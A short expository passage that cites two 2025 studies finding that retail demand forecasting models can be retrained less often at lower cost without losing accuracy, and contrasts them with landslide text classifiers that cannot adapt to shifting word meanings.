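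Many companies may retrain more often than they need to. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) studied models that each forecast the sales of many products at once. In one comparison, retraining as rarely as possible cut the average cost from $250,000 to $15,000, and forecasts were about as accurate as with continuous retraining. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) also reports that less frequent retraining kept forecasts accurate, made them more stable, and cut computing costs by up to 75%. One likely reason is that a forecasting model usually takes recent sales as an input, so it can follow a rise in demand without retraining. The landslide classifiers take only the text of a post as input, so they can't adjust in this way when a word changes its meaning.
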